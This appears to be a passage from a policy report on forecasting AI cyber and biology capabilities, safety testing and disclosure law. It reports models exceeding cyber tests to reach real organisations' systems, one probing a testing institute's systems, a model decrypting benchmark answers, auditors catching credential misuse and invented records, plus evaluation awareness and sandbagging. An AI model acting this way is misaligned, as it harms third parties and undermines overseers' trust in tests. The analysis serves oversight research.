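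The time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous is also uncertain, probably more so than the doubling time. Nobody knows what time horizon a model needs to shut down a power grid. If a forecaster guesses 32 hours and the right answer is 8, the danger comes two doublings earlier than forecast, which is 8 months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

UK AISI applies the method to hacking, and its estimates changed quickly. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February. Leaving out any single model used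 in the February estimate kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one odd result does not explain the change. By May, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had beaten both trends.

The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time. By a rough calculation, reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, which would have happened around the end of 2028 at eight months per doubling, or around August 2027 at 4.7 months. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. A government that planned around the published eight-month doubling time would have expected more than three years before models reached that level, and would have had about eight months. The size of the error is approximate,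 because six tasks are a small sample and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line.

AISI had not offered the curve as a prediction, and it stated that the data could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold. Its method was also nearing the limit of what it could measure. The longest task took an expert 12 hours, and without a strict limit on the amount of text each model could process, the newest models succeeded so often that the researchers could not calculate a horizon.

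Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, also stop measuring progress once models can solve all the problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models went from solving 27% of a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 to 76% that November. On a straight line, they would have reached 100% about six weeks later, but a perfect score would show only that the puzzles had become too easy. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve instead, which flattens near the top. This keeps the forecast from exceeding 100%, but it doesn't predict what a model can do beyond the test.

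The choice of test also affects how fast progress appears to be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". A forecaster could argue from these results for a leap, steady progress or no progress, depending on which difficulty level they thought mattered most.

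### What experts expected

Experts can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, but their record is also mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) predicted when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone was matching the best of five teams of virologists at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

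According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The median expert in the survey had said that this milestone would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts had expected the milestone in the next decade, but it was a few months away. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that experts were underestimating what models could already do, which explains part of their error. Regular testing can correct that kind of mistake more easily than better forecasting can.

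*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a newer study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. In the study, 77 people predicted the result of an experiment by the non-profit Active Site. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had the AI models of mid-2025. The forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three of the most important tasks.

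| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

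These two studies are compatible, since people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. A forecast of when AI will reach a test score is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of when it will cause harm. Governments would raise false alarms if they treated every benchmark record as an emergency, but they might get very little warning if they waited for proof that AI helps in the laboratory.

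Older forecasts of benchmark scores also erred in both directions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several tests a year later. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

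### From the weakest network to the hardest

UK AISI has also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack without help. The first one solved was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a 32-step attack route. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A partial score like Opus 4.6's can give warning of a jump, since that model had never finished the attack but was already getting halfway on average.

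Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not launched a new model in between, so anyone who forecast by counting launches would have missed this improvement.

The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Unlike its earlier ranges, this one had no planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

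On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (a technical fault stopped the twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

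Few forecasters could have been better placed than the institute's staff, who had designed the test, had tried earlier models on similar ones and often had access to new models before the public did. They had also kept revising their forecasts upwards during the year, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported, but progress was still faster than they predicted. If they started work on Zero Energy after the April result, it can't have been ready much before September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. So the prediction may have been wrong almost from the day the range was ready.

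Zero Energy is easier to break into than a well-run real network. No human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, which is reasonable when testing what a model can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The router mistake may have made the institute's prediction look worse than it was, but it can't explain why Sol never succeeded and its successor always did, unless Sol somehow faced a different network.

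### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, between the first and last of these results, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint forecast, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, signed by the heads of six agencies. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

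The agencies did not say what a model would be able to do, which systems it would threaten or how likely any of this was, so journalists interpreted the forecast differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities, then restricted to selected users, would be available to the public within the year. The CNN report carried by Scripps News described models that could launch attacks big enough to overwhelm governments and businesses. The agencies' wording supports either reading, although the first is about access and the second about damage.

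Events soon moved in the direction the agencies had described. About six weeks later, OpenAI delayed its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules. One way a model can reach it is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. By September, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. SecurityWeek reported that in the company's tests, the model had found two previously unknown flaws by itself and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

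Attacks also increased. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British department was the Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Reports may have risen partly because victims were looking harder for signs of AI, but the June forecast does not look like a false alarm.

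The forecast was also impossible to prove wrong, because "months" could mean two or twenty and the agencies stated no threshold. Mythos Preview had already beaten The Last Ones in April, so the agencies were partly describing an existing ability that they expected to improve and spread.

In the terms used earlier, the agencies' statement was a general warning with a short deadline. It was probably specific enough for a company's head of security to act on. The agencies listed five actions, including fixing software flaws faster, replacing unsupported systems and tightening control over who can log in. They admitted that none of these was new, and CyberScoop observed that the advice had hardly changed in decades. But "months" is a useful argument for someone who wants to use this year's budget for work planned for 2029. The statement offered almost nothing to a minister deciding whether to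 ask a company to hold back a model, or whether to protect hospitals before power stations.

Unlike this statement, UK AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was precise. It specified a test, a result and a date, but it was wrong. Vague forecasts are harder to prove wrong, so governments have good reason to ask for precise ones and track how often they are right.

Some later official forecasts are easier to check. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Diario TI reported that Haigh estimated in December that open-weight models would be able to beat something like Zero Energy during 2027. If he is right, defenders have between one and thirteen months to prepare for attackers whose access to such a model no company can cut off.

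### Gradual progress or no fire alarm?

Some people doubt that better forecasting could ever give a clear signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument for this view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

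"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% of the students reported it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that leaving is socially acceptable, which smoke alone does not do. He expects many signs that artificial general intelligence is approaching, but none that will make it socially acceptable to act on them.

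He also argues that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility, and three years later he built the first reactor to sustain one. An official who waits for experts to agree that the danger is close may therefore not act until it has arrived.

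Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave reasons to expect more notice in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Many groups are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes it almost as much. People would then see large effects on the economy before the most extreme ones. Christiano still expected growth far faster than any in history, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

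The cyber record partly supports each side. Progress was visible for years. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and models solved simple ranges before hard ones. Five governments also issued a joint public warning, which is about as close to an alarm as intelligence agencies come. At least on this subject, Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about whether officials would ever agree to acknowledge the danger. He seems closer to right about timing, since Zero Energy's builders misjudged how long it would last. His essay was about general intelligence, though, and hacking tests can't settle whether there will be a warning signal for that.

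The disagreement depends partly on whether AI will speed up its own development. All the trend calculations above assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, three doublings take just under ten months instead of twelve, and the gap widens with every further doubling. A forecaster who fits a constant rate to past data will then consistently predict capabilities later than they arrive. UK AISI's doubling-time estimates did shorten in 2026, but a few models over one year are too little data to tell whether this was the start of such a process or a single burst of progress.

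### Planning without a date

If dates are this unreliable, governments could plan without them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that officials stop ranking AI dangers by likelihood and instead ask what the state would need to be able to do in many different crises. For example, they could ask which agency would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers, and who would have the legal power to shut those computers down. Officials can answer these questions without knowing when a crisis will come.

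Influenza was at the top of Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. The national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. In December 2025, the government published an estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could do was doubling every eight months. At that rate, models that could reliably do eight-hour tasks were about three years away and would have fallen outside the assessment, but they arrived in spring 2026.

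The proposal is at an early stage. The team rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on its list, and did the rating itself. It judged that a government could not put the great majority of these in place during the crisis without preparing beforehand, which agrees with the comparison of lead time and response time. But preparation costs money, and a treasury will still want to know whether to pay for it this year or in five years. Mengesha and colleagues see some promise in "if-then" commitments, which fix in advance what a developer or government will do once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These commitments don't require a forecast of when that will happen, but they do require someone to test the model and recognise that it has reached that level.

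## Do safety tests reveal dangerous capabilities before release?

Capability evaluations have revealed dangerous abilities before release, most clearly in hacking. An evaluation that finds no dangerous abilities is weaker evidence, and such results are getting harder to trust as models become better at recognising tests.

### How a test gives warning

The idea of using tests as an early warning of extreme risks comes mainly from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The team of 21 came from the leading developers, universities and non-profits, and included Whittlestone and Clark, whose earlier plan would have let governments see little more than a customer sees. The paper proposed that developers test weaker models before a large training run, test the new model regularly during the run, and test it again before and after release. If the results were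 bad enough, the developer would delay or pause training. It would also report its findings to outsiders such as regulators. A government that received those reports could learn of a danger months before the product went on sale.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to, for example by pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

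To run a capability evaluation, testers first choose a threat, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network. They can't attack a real hospital, so they build a substitute task, which may be breaking into a simulated network. For biology, Anthropic asked experts to use Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model of November 2026, on problems such as one involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The testers then try to get the model's best performance and compare it with a threshold.

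In the biology exercise quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 people who worked on the bacteriophage problem said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Without that number, a government can't tell how close the model came or guess which later model will reach the threshold.

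Testers also need to leave a margin, because the model may be better than the test showed and its successors will be better still. Suppose models become dangerous when they can do tasks of length $H^*$. Let $e$ be the factor by which the test understates a model's ability, $d$ the doubling time of task length, and $t$ the longest time that could pass between a model reaching the alarm level and the government finishing its response. Then the alarm should go off at

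$$H_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{H^*}{e \times 2^{\,t/d}}.$$

Suppose the dangerous task length is 32 hours, the test understates ability by a factor of two, and task length doubles every four months. Testers run the test monthly and the government needs seven months to respond, as in the water utilities example, so $t$ is eight months, enough time for two doublings. The alarm level is therefore 32 ÷ (2 × 4) = 4 hours. A government that waited for a test result of 32 hours would act far too late.

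However, a wide margin can make a warning come too early. If the test captured the model's full ability and the doubling time was eight months, a four-hour result would come two years before the danger. By the time the danger arrived, officials might well have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

Much of the 2023 proposal has become normal practice. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of how coding agents respond to malicious users, traces the work that followed, including tests of Google's Gemini models in five areas of risk and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when a model's risks become unacceptable. By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier models. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers now also covers the weak points. According to Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, the code calls for scientifically rigorous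 evaluations, safety margins, and methods of drawing out a model's abilities that guard against deliberate underperformance. Independent auditing has lagged, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

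Testing a model's full capabilities requires a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with an attack looks incapable. It also requires good instructions, suitable software and enough computing power. When UK AISI measured hacking ability in spring 2026, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the limit made models easier to compare, but that the institute acknowledged it was low. In other experiments, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the newest models benefited most from higher limits. A test with a fixed limit may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation of models by more than the last, and a well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the test allows.

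People also find better ways to use a model after its release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, although the model itself had not changed. Shevlane and colleagues used this example to show that a whole research community can overlook an ability. They added that a model might one day use other models as tools, including some built after it was tested. A developer can retest a closed model as new tools appear, and restrict it if the results are bad. If the model is open-weight, the government can only learn from retesting what attackers already have, because the developer can't restrict copies that people have downloaded.

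The tasks may also be a poor match for the threat. The written virology test overstated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Other tests understate a danger. Many safety tests check whether the model refuses a single request, but a patient user can approach the same request gradually over a long conversation. Business Standard reported that Anthropic criticised such tests for this reason in a 13 November paper. UK AISI has said its own alignment tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

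Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with a real internet connection and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but less like the conditions in which a criminal would use the model. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of harm during testing, citing a case in which testers used a model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website.

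Good tests take time. An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would be a long delay for a company that hopes to launch next month, and competitors may release newer models before the trial ends. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum testing period, with guaranteed time for outside testers. Some outside testers have had no time, including UK AISI, which could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

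Tests can also overstate an ability when a model cheats. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to a benchmark online and decrypt them instead of solving the problems. During one UK AISI hacking test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, setting off a security alert. Cheating that testers notice usually gives them a separate reason to worry about the model, but if they miss it, they may raise a false alarm about the ability they meant to measure.

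### Rare behaviour

Some failures happen so seldom that testers are unlikely to see them, even when the tests are realistic. If a model behaves dangerously with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ tests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 tests is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, so testers will probably miss it. But if people then use the model a million times, it should occur about 1,000 times.

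| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 500 tests | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 attempts | 99% | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 39% | 1,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

Testers would need to run about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,000 uses. If they ran 500 tests and never saw it, they could be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 6 of every 1,000 uses, which could still mean thousands of cases in a million uses.

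How much rare dangerous behaviour matters depends on the harm it could do. A model that helps to cause an epidemic in one conversation is dangerous even if a million others are harmless. Rarity is also a weak defence against hackers, who can keep trying if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. Testers who report only an average success rate may make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic's records give an idea of how rare some real failures are. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. A testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts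 (records of what the model did). That is one case per 47,000 transcripts, so a random sample of 500 would have had about a 1% chance of including any.

The search had also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case in them. It dated from January, so the company had held the evidence for about seven months. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A test gives warning only once someone notices what happened in it, and at this scale people depend on other AI systems to read most of the transcripts.

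One response is to look for rare failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI "auditor" agents that use a lot of computing power to vary the task and the setting until a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This method can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss, but it can't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the auditors try to provoke them.

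### Models that recognise a test

The calculation above also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Models increasingly have some idea of when people are testing them. OpenAI notes that newer models are better at spotting made-up data and inconsistencies, so they may recognize a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

UK AISI examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute's technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

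The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model had the same suspicion during real work. If it had that suspicion in 96% of its real work too, it could not save its good behaviour for tests, because it could not tell the two apart. If it rarely had the suspicion in real work, the test results would be much harder to trust.

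Anthropic has used interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model, to look for cases in which a model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found evidence of this in 43% of its test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

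It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being assessed, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only one kind of behaviour, and a model with something to hide might not behave worse in tests.

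Testers sometimes give up on drawing conclusions. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring how well a model can evade detection and using that to decide how much to trust the results of its alignment tests.

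The main worry about capability evaluations is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and so looks less dangerous than it is. A government relying on these tests for warning would be falsely reassured. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that some models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). That finding is a year old and predates all the Mythos models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it unlikely that its models had strong covert capabilities, but listed as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed and that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

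### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In that risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, METR published a review of this claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

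Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an official who read only the public version would have been too optimistic.

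Someone can consistently believe that a risk is low and doubt that the tests would look any different if it were high. But then the reassurance comes from the limits of the models' abilities, and it will end as they improve. It is also hard to tell when that will happen. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were getting harder to measure as well.

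METR had much better access for a second review, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that models might speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. The two had much the same evidence but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, so a government that waited for the outside opinion would have lost most of the lead time that an early warning threshold is supposed to provide.

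### Where tests work best

People who favour testing can reply that it has already caught dangerous capabilities before release. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic deemed Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in essentially all major software. Anthropic gave security firms and other partners access so that they could begin repairs. OpenAI likewise delayed Astra because of concerns about its hacking ability.

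This is an improvement on the past, because testing produced a warning that people could act on. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what people might do with it, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had found specific flaws and could show them to the companies that needed to fix them.

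These successes don't show how often tests fail, because a dangerous ability that testers missed stays unknown until someone else finds it. But they suggest that tests work best for hacking. Testers can easily check whether an attack worked, since the model either retrieves the protected file or doesn't. They can also repeat the attack hundreds of times at modest cost, on a simulated network that runs much the same software as a real one. UK AISI's cyber ranges had design flaws, but their results gave the British government hard evidence of a change in ability within months.

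Tests are less informative for biological weapons. They measure written knowledge well, but testers can't safely try to make a weapon. Instead, they use harmless substitutes and rely on experts' opinions of whether a plan would work. Trials in real laboratories give better evidence, but they are slow and have few participants.

Safety tests are weakest for loss of control, where the danger depends on what a model would choose to do if it had a real opportunity. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to game the benchmarks. A developer could meet every reporting duty and still have little to tell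 a government about this danger.

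## What does the law require developers to disclose, and when?

The main AI laws in Europe, the United States and China do not require a developer to tell a government about a dangerous test result as soon as it finds one. Between them, they require notice that a large model is in training, a report when a model is released, periodic summaries of the risks from a company's own use of its models, and a report after something has gone wrong. Notice of training comes early but reveals almost nothing about what the model will be able to do. Release reports contain much more but may appear on the same day as the model.

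### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly imposed a broader disclosure duty. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order covered any company training, or intending to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was $10^{23}$.

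These companies had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, how they protected the model from theft, who held its parameters and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Under that rule, officials could have known about a training run up to six months before it began.

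The order gave officials no power to stop a model. It may also have produced little information, since no model known at the time had used $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. No federal reporting duty has replaced it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither BIS nor CAISI has a mandate to collect reports of AI incidents, and both Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord depend on companies' cooperation.

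The laws that now matter most come from the European Union, three American states and China.

| Law | Trigger | Who receives the information | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above $10^{25}$ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Training above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
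| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Same as New York |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | The Cyberspace Administration | Set by other laws; regulators can also suspend the service |

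### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble says that developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross it. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission expects developers to estimate the number of operations before a large training run starts.

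This is the earliest notice that any of these laws requires about a particular model. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the condition, which it can do with a calculation. The notice tells officials that a certain company is training a large model, which the business press may already have reported. This general warning can help them decide which company to contact.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs it must give the AI Office, the EU's regulator, a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, covering its risks, its test results and the reasons for releasing it. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report first and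 the full one up to 15 working days later. The office may then not see the full test results until three weeks after customers have started using the model.

The code also sets deadlines for incidents, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
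| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short, and a report on one incident may give advance warning of the next. A report of a break-in at one hospital could alert officials in time to protect others, though it would come too late for the first hospital.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its new powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model to test it, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed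 the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The Commission started using these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers about a model are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

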